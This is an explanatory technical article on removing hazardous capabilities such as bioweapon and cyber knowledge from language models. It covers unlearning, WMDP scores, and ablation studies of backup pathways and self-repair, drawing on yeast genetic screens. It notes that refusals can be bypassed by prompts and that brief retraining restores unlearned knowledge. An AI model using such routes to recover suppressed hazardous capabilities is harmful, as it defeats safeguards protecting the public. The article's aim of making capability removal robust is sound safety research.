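# Removing dangerous capabilities from neural networks with layered backup pathways

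## Capability removal, knockouts and backup pathways

Capability removal means changing a trained AI model so that it can no longer do a given thing, rather than so that it refuses to. Developers want it mainly for language models whose training text included material useful for building biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Training a model to refuse requests for help with these weapons leaves the knowledge in place, and attackers can find prompts that get around the refusal. A model without the knowledge would be unable to provide it, whatever the prompt. The usual method is unlearning, which means further training or editing meant to delete chosen knowledge or skills while keeping the rest.

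After a developer edits a model, its score on a test of hazardous knowledge may fall to chance. The edit may have removed the capability or only suppressed it, and the score would be the same either way. If the capability later returns, one possible reason is that the network had several pathways for it, and the edit disabled one but left another that could take over. Geneticists have long faced a similar problem. When they disabled genes one at a time, the organism often functioned as before, so they began disabling genes in combination.

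### Unlearning and the WMDP test

An unlearning method typically works with two collections of text: a forget set, which exemplifies what should go, and a retain set, which stands for everything else. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set so that the model finds that text less predictable. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, note that this tends to damage unrelated abilities too. Another family, representation misdirection, acts on the model's internal activity (its activations). It minimises a sum of two terms,

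L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where L_forget is the squared distance between the edited model's activations on hazardous text and an uninformative target, L_retain is the squared distance between its activations on harmless text and those of the original model, and α sets the balance.

Many researchers measure the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Each question has four possible answers, so guessing yields 25%. The published version has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge rather than weapon recipes, because publishing questions about recipes would help attackers. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues also tested their models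 on 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

An early version of their method lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports similar drops for the published method, RMU, from 63.7% to 27.3% on biology and from 44.0% to 26.7% on cybersecurity.

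Li and colleagues argue that a model scoring near 25% probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They also looked for hidden remnants of that knowledge with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The probe recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. This is evidence of deletion, but it covers only that kind of probe. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that brief retraining after RMU restored about 28 percentage points of Zephyr's score.

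*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) treats low WMDP accuracy alone as insufficient evidence of selective forgetting, because a model that the edit has broken also scores 25%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest answer is correct in 42% of the biology questions, so a model that knew no biology could score about 42% by always picking it. A score of 27% is lower than that, which suggests (though it doesn't prove) that the edit disrupted how the model handles multiple-choice questions as well as what it knows about biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) offers a subset of 868 questions that avoids such shortcuts.

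Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three depths of removal. Behavioural suppression stops the model from expressing hazardous knowledge under ordinary prompts. Representation-level attenuation weakens the internal encoding of that knowledge. True forgetting leaves a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, but that no method they reviewed reliably achieves it.

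### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description that much later work follows. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. With h for the stream at one token, a layer computes

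h_new = h + Attention(h) + MLP(h + Attention(h)),

leaving out some rescaling.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens and adds its output to the stream. In "The Colosseum is in", a head can copy information about the landmark to the final word, where the model predicts what comes next. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each token's vector separately. Its neurons are the individual numbers in its middle layer, which typically has four times as many numbers as the stream. The model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

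A unit is any part of the network that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as a head, a neuron, or a learned feature. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so the concepts end up "smeared" across the network (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). Researchers train a second, small network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate these concepts into learned features.

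Later units take their input from the sum that earlier units add to. Switching off an early head therefore removes its contribution and changes the input to every later unit. A later unit may then contribute more than before, which can partly restore the output, an effect called self-repair.

### Ablation

Ablation means switching off a unit, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, to see what changes. The choice of value affects the result.

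Zero ablation sets a unit's output to zero, but nothing in training makes zero a neutral value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant unit can give later units inputs unlike any they normally receive. Some of those later units may matter for the task, in which case the experimenter can mistake the irrelevant unit for an important one. Mean ablation instead substitutes the unit's average output over a reference set of texts, which keeps the stream closer to normal. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.

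Resample ablation replaces a unit's output with the output the same unit produces on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer to choose that input deliberately in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For example, an experimenter can run the model on "The Louvre is in", save a unit's output, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the unit carried information about the landmark. Units that only detect an English sentence about a place give the same output on both prompts, so swapping their outputs has no effect. The result is narrower, however, because it holds only for the difference between the two prompts.

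### Knockouts and synthetic lethality

In a knockout, the genetic counterpart of ablation, the experimenter disables a gene and observes the organism. The experimenter often measures fitness, which in yeast usually means growth rate. Most single knockouts leave yeast alive. According to *Genetic compensation*, only about 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory.

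The other 80% may still have functions. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, point out that if two genes back each other up, removing either one has no visible effect, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that neither matters. In their computer model of yeast metabolism, single knockouts missed at least a third of the genes that contribute significantly to growth. The missed genes contributed little to overall growth, but single knockouts did much worse at identifying the genes behind particular tasks, such as making one amino acid. The result for particular tasks seems the closer parallel for capability removal, which targets one ability and not the survival of the whole model.

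Synthetic lethality occurs when two or more knockouts are each harmless alone but fatal together. Early fruit-fly researchers found that flies survived a mutation in either *Bar* or *glass* but died early in development if they had both. A lethal pair doesn't always mean that one gene backs up the other. *Synthetic Genetic Targeting of Genome Instability in Cancer* lists parallel pathways among the mechanisms, but also partial damage to two proteins in a single pathway, which can still work if only one of them is damaged. A knockout with no visible effect doesn't always indicate a backup either. *Beyond Mendel* notes that the laboratory may never have created the conditions in which the gene matters. A capability test can likewise leave out the questions that would show an effect.

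### Two routes to one task

A network that has to answer one question, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, might have two routes, P and Q, that can each produce the right answer alone. Another network might need both routes to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first arrangement an OR gate and the second an AND gate.

| Routes disabled | Either route suffices (OR) | Both routes necessary (AND) |
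|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 0 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 |

In the OR network, ablating one route at a time has no effect, which may lead a researcher to conclude that neither route matters. Their effect appears only when both are ablated together. In the AND network, ablating either route destroys the answer, and ablating both has no further effect.

A cut set is a set of units whose removal stops the function, and it is minimal if removing only some of those units would not stop it. The OR network has one minimal cut set, containing both P and Q, while the AND network has two, one containing only P and the other only Q.

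The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the effect expected from the smaller sets. If the effect is measured as loss of score and losses are expected to add, the interaction is 1 − (0 + 0) = +1 for the OR network and 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 for the AND network. If the remaining scores are expected to multiply instead, the AND network has no interaction, because its predicted score of 0 × 0 = 0 matches the true score. The OR network still has an interaction, because its predicted score is 1 × 1 = 1 and its true score is 0. An interaction is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter states the scale.

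Whether a backup seems to exist can depend on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose routes P and Q each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, giving it a lead of 6 over every wrong one. Ablating either route halves the lead to 3, but the right answer still ranks first, so multiple-choice accuracy doesn't change. Ablating both removes the lead and reduces accuracy to chance. Judged by accuracy, Q looks like a backup that matters only once P is gone, even though it contributed 3 throughout and the two routes don't interact on the logit scale. This concern applies to WMDP, where scoring takes the answer letter with the highest logit.

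Restoring routes one at a time gives the opposite result from disabling them. If both routes start out disabled, switching either one back on recovers the answer in the OR network, so single restorations find both routes there, but they find neither in the AND network. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend restoration for finding parallel parts. The method requires a starting point at which every route already fails. A changed prompt can supply one, because with "The Louvre is in" no route carries information about the Colosseum.

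### Three things called redundancy

Writers use "redundancy" for arrangements that behave quite differently under ablation.

The simplest backup is an identical copy, like the second engine of a twin-engine boat. Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, call this pure redundancy, meaning that two components have identical functions in every context. Duplicate genes start out this way. In neural networks, *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites work showing that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons.

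Biologists use the term degeneracy for components that overlap in some functions and differ in others. Sails and oars, for example, both propel a boat, but they use different mechanisms and suit different weather. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, give an example from the worm *C. elegans*. Two of its genes restrain the same growth signal, one by inhibiting a protein called Ras and the other by promoting the breakdown of a receptor further upstream. The worm's egg-laying organ develops excess tissue only if both genes are disabled. Transformers may have something comparable, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function.

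In the remaining case, many units each contribute a little to one function, so there are no separate routes to count. The same 2025 paper on redundancy cites the finding that dropping random neurons from a network's intermediate layers hardly lowers its accuracy. If a thousand neurons each add 0.006 to a lead of 6 logits, removing any ten lowers the lead by 0.06, and removing half still leaves a lead of 3. No pair or triple of neurons stands out, and their effects don't interact on the logit scale, however many the experimenter removes.

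In genetics, duplicate genes seem to provide the smaller share of backup. *Buffering by gene duplicates* cites one estimate that duplicates account for 23–59% of the cases in which yeast can do without a gene, and others of 15–28%. Talavera, Robertson and Lovell (2013), in *The Role of Protein Interactions in Mediating Essentiality and Synthetic Lethality*, found that duplication explains only a minority of synthetic lethal pairs. Whether neural networks have the same mixture is unknown. If they do, a developer who looks for backups by searching for units that resemble the removed one will miss most of them.

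### The two questions

The return of a removed capability is only weak evidence of a backup pathway, because it has other possible causes. The edit may have blocked the output but left the original route intact. The model may also rebuild the capability from harmless knowledge, as when it combines basic programming concepts into a security exploit, a possibility that Barez and colleagues stress. Retraining may also teach the material afresh. The backup explanation makes the more specific prediction that some units should matter little in the original model and much more after the edit, and that disabling them as well should make the capability harder to recover.

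An experimenter must also decide how many units to disable at once, which is called the order of the test. Testing pairs is not always enough, because a function with three routes that are each sufficient survives the ablation of any one or two of them. The number of possible sets grows steeply with the order. A thousand units form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Large models have far more units than that, so experimenters have to justify both the order at which they stop and the sets they try.

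## How transformers keep working after a component is removed

The best-documented backups in a language model are in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

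### The indirect-object circuit

One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together do roughly this. Early heads detect that "John" has occurred before and record where. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 bring that information to the final word, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0.

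Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they reduce the loss when the model makes a confident mistake.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They used mean ablation, with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but carried no information about who received the drink. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads now supplied the name. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers.

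The number eight depends on their choice to keep only heads with an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit, which they describe as arbitrary. Before the ablation, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two mainly follow the subject, "John". These differences make the group closer to an example of degeneracy than to a set of identical copies.

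The list of backups may also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model, then compared the effects. The effects were similar for random sets of heads and for whole classes such as the name movers. But a greedy search found sets whose removal left the circuit's margin and the model's margin up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original margin. Something outside the circuit evidently matters after some removals.

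### The hand-off in numbers

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the hand-off again. They tracked each head's direct contribution, which is how much its own output adds to the margin, excluding any influence on later units. In the intact model the margin was 2.57, of which the eight backups together contributed 0.57. After the three name movers were removed, the backups' contribution roughly tripled to 1.68, and the margin fell by only 11%, to 2.29.

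Removing the name mover heads and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group separately. This is a positive interaction on the logit scale, which is expected if one group can compensate for the loss of the other.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' increased contribution was helping to preserve the answer. They removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57 logits, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had grown. Other units may have compensated for some of the rest. Freezing eight random heads lowered the margin by 0.27, but this control is noisy, with a spread of 0.37.

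The backup heads were already contributing before the experimenters removed anything. Their contribution grew as the experimenters removed one, two and then three name movers, while the contribution of random heads stayed flat.

### Evidence from other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that the network learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. They tested factual recall with 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

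Researchers ablated one whole transformer layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers.

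Later layers partly compensated for the ablated layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation there came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less.

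A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment covered every head of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, over a million tokens of its training data. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

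If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in Pythia and in several other model families. The repair was usually partial, and it varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect was not clearly related to the damage from removing them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

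### Rescaling

Rushing and Nanda found repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or neuron exists to respond. The cause is LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. It divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream. The new divisor S′ is then smaller, and everything that remains is amplified:

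change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This drop is less than half of the head's 0.5 contribution, even though no other unit changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. The amount also depends on the type of ablation, so some apparent backup is a by-product of the experiment. On the tokens where one head in the smaller Pythia-160M contributed most, rescaling amplified the remaining logits 91% of the time under resample ablation and every time under zero ablation.

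However, rescaling does not explain most of the backups' growth in importance in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues held the LayerNorm divisors at their values from the intact model, the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much.

### Units that stop lowering the answer

Another mechanism involves later units that partly cancel an earlier unit's contribution to the answer. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early unit that adds x to a logit and a later unit that responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the early unit also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Measured against the early unit's direct effect of x, this counts as 0.7x of self-repair. They call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

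They traced much of this compensation to small numbers of MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most responsive neuron in the final layer replaced at least 10% of one removed head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. A search on a few prompts would therefore miss most of the neurons involved.

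Attention heads can do the same thing. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. This description accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. When the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the head suppresses it less. The two negative heads produced 39% of the self-repair among later heads in the indirect-object task.

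McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name when the name mover heads have copied it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more. Because they copy what they attend to, this raises the name's logit.

Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the answer in the residual stream. On this view, several heads can do the same job, but the earliest one usually does it, and its output keeps later heads from doing it too. If the earliest head is removed, that output is missing, so a later head does the job. As evidence, they fed the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began copying names. One piece of evidence against the hypothesis is that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the removal of heads that perform some basic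 operations, such as attending to the previous token.

### Ablation as a dose

Each of these studies compared an intact model with a damaged one. Testing only two levels of damage can't show whether a unit switches on once damage reaches some level or responds in proportion throughout. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the damage gradually, and they argue that self-repair comes from responses that were present all along.

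They used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The models' main task was to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the model's total effect on the verdict. They then studied later "directions", which are single neurons or similarly small components of heads and MLP layers.

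The dose λ sets how much of the core's true-or-false signal remains. If m is the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two partner statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement, the experimenter sets the activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ.

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement is true, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value.

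At each dose, the experimenter also replaces a later direction's activation with its value on the partner statement and records how far the verdict margin falls. That fall is the direction's contribution, E. Ahmad and colleagues propose that it follows a straight line, which they call an affine law:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The "own" term is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal. The slope γ measures how the direction's contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on and contributes less as it weakens.

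One neuron in Gemma shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. On true statements, its "own" term is −0.33 and its slope is −0.73, so it contributes −1.06 in the intact model and −0.33 once the core's signal is removed. Someone comparing only those two states would see its contribution rise by 0.73 and might conclude that it had taken over, but it still lowers the margin. It supports the verdict only when the core's signal is reversed (λ = −1), where it contributes +0.40.

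Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1. When they tested the lines at ½ and −½, the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. LayerNorm rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

The researchers also tested the law on GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of sentences with the names swapped. They varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. The suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Of the other three heads, 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded, and 11.10 had a curved response that became linear once they also controlled 10.7.

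### Limits of the dose law

Most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their directions in advance, keeping those whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to those directions, which would not include a backup whose output has no such readable meaning.

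The law is certified only for doses between −1 and 1. Below −1, the response levels off and the line overpredicts it. Ordinary ablations can fall outside this range. Mean-ablating head 9.6 in GPT-2 small typically gives a dose near 0, but the dose is out of range for 40% of sentence pairs.

Even within the fitted range, the law may not be exactly linear. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would predict well, and a quadratic through the same three points predicted them better than the line did. The results still count against a sharp switch in the average response. But each average covers roughly 500 pairs of statements, so it could look smooth even if individual prompts switched sharply at different doses.

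The GPT-2 test also seems to leave much of the original hand-off unexplained. Two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as the heads that the researchers varied, so they could not respond to the changes. The slopes of the other six add up to about 0.26 logits, whereas Gong and colleagues saw the backups' contribution rise by 1.11. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies define contribution differently and Ahmad and colleagues left name mover 10.0 free.

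### Recruited or standing compensation

Gong and colleagues describe removal as activating a dormant backup unit later in the network. Ahmad and colleagues reply that this later unit was already opposing the removed one, and that removal only ends the opposition. The first account can be called recruited compensation and the second standing compensation.

A transformer's weights don't change while it processes a prompt, and it has no separate mechanism for detecting damage. Under both accounts, a later unit's output is a fixed function of its input. The accounts differ on the shape of that function and on whether the unit helps or hinders the answer in the intact model.

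McGrath and colleagues had already distinguished backup units from opposing units in a toy model. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a primary unit adds 1 to the margin, and only one later unit can also affect it. That unit could be a backup, which adds 1 only if the primary is missing, or an opposing unit, which subtracts 0.7 of whatever the primary adds.

| Units removed | Margin with a backup | Margin with an opposing unit |
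|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 |
| Primary | 1 | 0 |
| Later unit | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, removing the two units together does more damage than their separate effects would predict. With the backup, the interaction is +1 in lost margin, as in the earlier OR network. With the opposing unit, it is 0.3 − (0.3 − 0.7) = +0.7, because removing that unit alone raises the margin. The 1.9-fold damage in GPT-2 small therefore doesn't distinguish backups from opposing units. The freezing experiment doesn't either, because an opposing unit frozen at its normal output would keep subtracting 0.7 after the primary was removed, which would also lower the margin.

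The sign of the contribution is more informative. Together, the eight backup heads raised the margin by 0.57 before the removal and by 1.68 after it, so as a group they supported the answer both times. Their slope can still be negative, because a negative slope only means that they contribute more when the name movers contribute less. "Counterweight" fits head 10.7 well, but it can mislead for the backup heads because it suggests that they worked against the answer. "Dormant" is also inaccurate, because they were already helping before the removal and their contribution grew gradually.

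Both kinds of compensation therefore seem to occur in the same circuit, and a study of larger models supports this. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) divides self-repair on the indirect-object task into its sources. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the researchers ablated the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression by heads like 10.7 supplied 0.32 of this, other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, and LayerNorm supplied the rest. The suppression share, about a third, is close to McDougall and colleagues' 39% for GPT-2 small. The 0.51 is a net figure that combines backup with the effect of any other units that merely stopped lowering the answer's logit, and changes that hurt the answer may cancel part of the true backup.

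### What each account implies for finding backups

If backups become active only after a component is removed, a search of the intact model can miss them. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single units in an intact model can't always distinguish a completely silent backup from an irrelevant unit. The searcher has to remove the primary units first and then test everything else, which is the idea behind conditional co-ablation. The findings apply only to the set of units removed, so a different removal requires a new search.

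If compensation is already active before anything is removed, a searcher can find candidate backups by slightly changing the primary unit's signal and measuring which later units respond. The weights alone also give some guidance. Ahmad and colleagues compared what the core writes to the residual stream with what each later direction reads from it, and the match predicted the ranking of slope sizes with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But it predicted each direction's ordinary effect on the verdict about as well, so a strong match isn't specific to compensation.

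Many of the candidates found this way will be suppressors, and removing them won't help remove a capability. In the table, removing the opposing unit alone raises the margin from 0.3 to 1, and removing it after the primary changes nothing. A suppressor that stops suppressing can restore only as much as it was subtracting. In GPT-2 XL, the suppression heads Gupta and colleagues identified were subtracting 0.41 logits in total. If a capability survives the loss of its main route, some other unit must be supplying it, and a searcher can recognise that unit by its positive contribution after the removal.

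The balance between the two kinds may also change with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, after removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model recovered the entire loss, while the largest still had a deficit of about 0.38, partly because it had less suppression to release (about 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smallest).

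Large models can have many backups even when their net recovery is small. In the 12-billion-parameter model, under somewhat heavier damage, the later heads together restored only 0.07 logits. Yet when the researchers prevented selected heads from responding, the loss grew by about 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses partly cancel, though they haven't tested this. The helpful responses were also more spread out in this model, where it took 34 heads to supply at least 90% of them, compared with one head in the one-billion-parameter model.

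## How pairwise genetic screens find backup genes

*Systematic genetic analysis with ordered arrays of yeast deletion mutants* (2001) introduced the synthetic genetic array, which let yeast geneticists search for backup genes on a large scale. The method combines a mutation in one chosen gene, the query, with mutations in thousands of other genes, one at a time. If a double mutant grows much worse than expected from its two single mutants, the genes may back each other up. The first screens used eight query genes and found 291 interactions among 204 genes.

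### Crossing a query with an array

*TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure. The array is a grid of yeast colonies, each missing one gene that it can grow without. A robot mates the query strain with every colony on the grid. The resulting cells have two sets of chromosomes, with the query mutation in one and the array mutation in the other. These cells then form spores, which have a single set, and some spores inherit both mutations. Each mutation comes with its own drug-resistance marker, so only double mutants grow on a medium containing both drugs. Software measures the size of each colony from an image as an estimate of fitness.

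Deletion only works for genes that yeast can live without. For essential genes, researchers use temperature-sensitive mutants, in which the gene works at a low temperature and partly fails at a higher one. Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) grew these mutants at a temperature where the cells survive but grow more slowly (*A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*).

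To tell whether two mutations interact, the experimenter needs the fitness of each single mutant as well as the double mutant, ideally after the same handling, because either mutation might slow growth on its own. To measure the array mutants, Costanzo and colleagues crossed the array with a control strain that carried the query's drug marker at a site where it has no effect on growth. The resulting colonies went through the same steps as the double mutants but lacked only the array gene. On average, the fitness estimate used 350 control screens for each array strain and 17 for each query strain. This repetition is worthwhile because an error in one gene's fitness affects the score of every pair that includes it.

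Colony size also depends on the conditions of the experiment. Costanzo and colleagues model it as

C = f × t × s × e,

where f is fitness, t is incubation time, s combines the systematic effects of the experiment and e is random noise. Peters (2020), in *mSphere of Influence*, notes that variation within and between plates can dominate the genetic signal unless researchers remove it. Ablations in a neural network have no plate effects, but they need the same kind of control: the effect of each single ablation, measured on the same prompts as the double ablation.

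### Scoring a pair

The interaction score is

ε = f_ij − f_i · f_j,

where f_i and f_j are the fitnesses of the two single mutants and f_ij is that of the double mutant, with normal yeast at 1. The product f_i · f_j is the expected fitness if the two mutations act independently. If one mutant has a fitness of 0.9 and the other 0.8, the double mutant should have a fitness of 0.72. If its fitness is actually 0.10, then ε = 0.10 − 0.72 = −0.62, a strong negative interaction. The score measures remaining fitness and not lost fitness, so a backup gives a negative number here, whereas it gave a positive one in the earlier ablation examples.

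A positive interaction means that the double mutant grows better than expected. Suppose two proteins belong to one complex, and losing either one disables the complex and lowers fitness to 0.7. Losing the other as well does no further harm, so the double mutant's fitness is also 0.7. The expected fitness is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so ε = +0.21. However, Usaj and colleagues note that most positive interactions in yeast don't connect genes in the same complex or even genes with related functions. Many seem to reflect general effects on cell division or on how cells make and dispose of proteins.

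The multiplicative expectation matters most when the single mutants have low fitness. If both have a fitness of 0.5, the expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.25, so a double mutant at 0.10 has a negative interaction of −0.15. If the fitness losses were added instead, the expected fitness would be 0, and the same double mutant would have a positive interaction of +0.10.

Costanzo and colleagues suggest three cut-offs. All three require p < 0.05, where p is the probability of a deviation at least this large if the genes don't interact. The lenient cut-off has no other requirement. The intermediate one also requires ε below −0.08 or above 0.08, and the strict one requires ε below −0.12 or above 0.16. *Dominance from the perspective of gene–gene and gene–chemical interactions* (Gladki, Zielenkiewicz and Kaczanowski, 2015) uses the strict cut-off. An ε below −0.35 usually indicates synthetic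 lethality.

That last cut-off can miss lethal pairs. If the expected fitness is only 0.25, a double mutant that dies scores only −0.25. The measure works best when each knockout is nearly harmless alone, which is also when single knockouts are least informative.

Partial damage to a single pathway can also produce a negative score. Costanzo and colleagues weakened essential genes without deleting them, and found negative interactions in 63% of the pairs that encode parts of the same protein complex. Negative scores from complete deletions of nonessential genes are better evidence of backup, because deleting a second gene from a pathway that has already lost a necessary part usually does little further harm.

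### What the yeast screens found

Tong, Lesage and colleagues (2004), in *Global Mapping of the Yeast Genetic Interaction Network*, crossed 132 query genes with about 4,700 mutants. They confirmed about 4,000 pairs that were synthetic lethal or "sick" (the double mutant survives but grows poorly). *Modeling synthetic lethality* reports 4,532 interactions among 614,460 tested pairs in the same data, or 0.7%.

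Even this low rate probably overstates how common such pairs are. Tong and colleagues chose queries from a few processes, such as cell-wall construction and DNA repair. They also dropped about 20% of the queries they tried because the first screen produced no more hits than a normal strain would. The queries they kept had between 1 and 146 confirmed interactions each, with an average of 34.

Two genes that interact with the same third gene are much more likely to interact with each other. Tong and colleagues took three query genes and tested whether the partners of each query also interacted with one another. Of the 2,561 pairs tested, 18% to 24% interacted, depending on the query, compared with about 1% in the ordinary screens. Only 2% of the interactions were between genes with related sequences.

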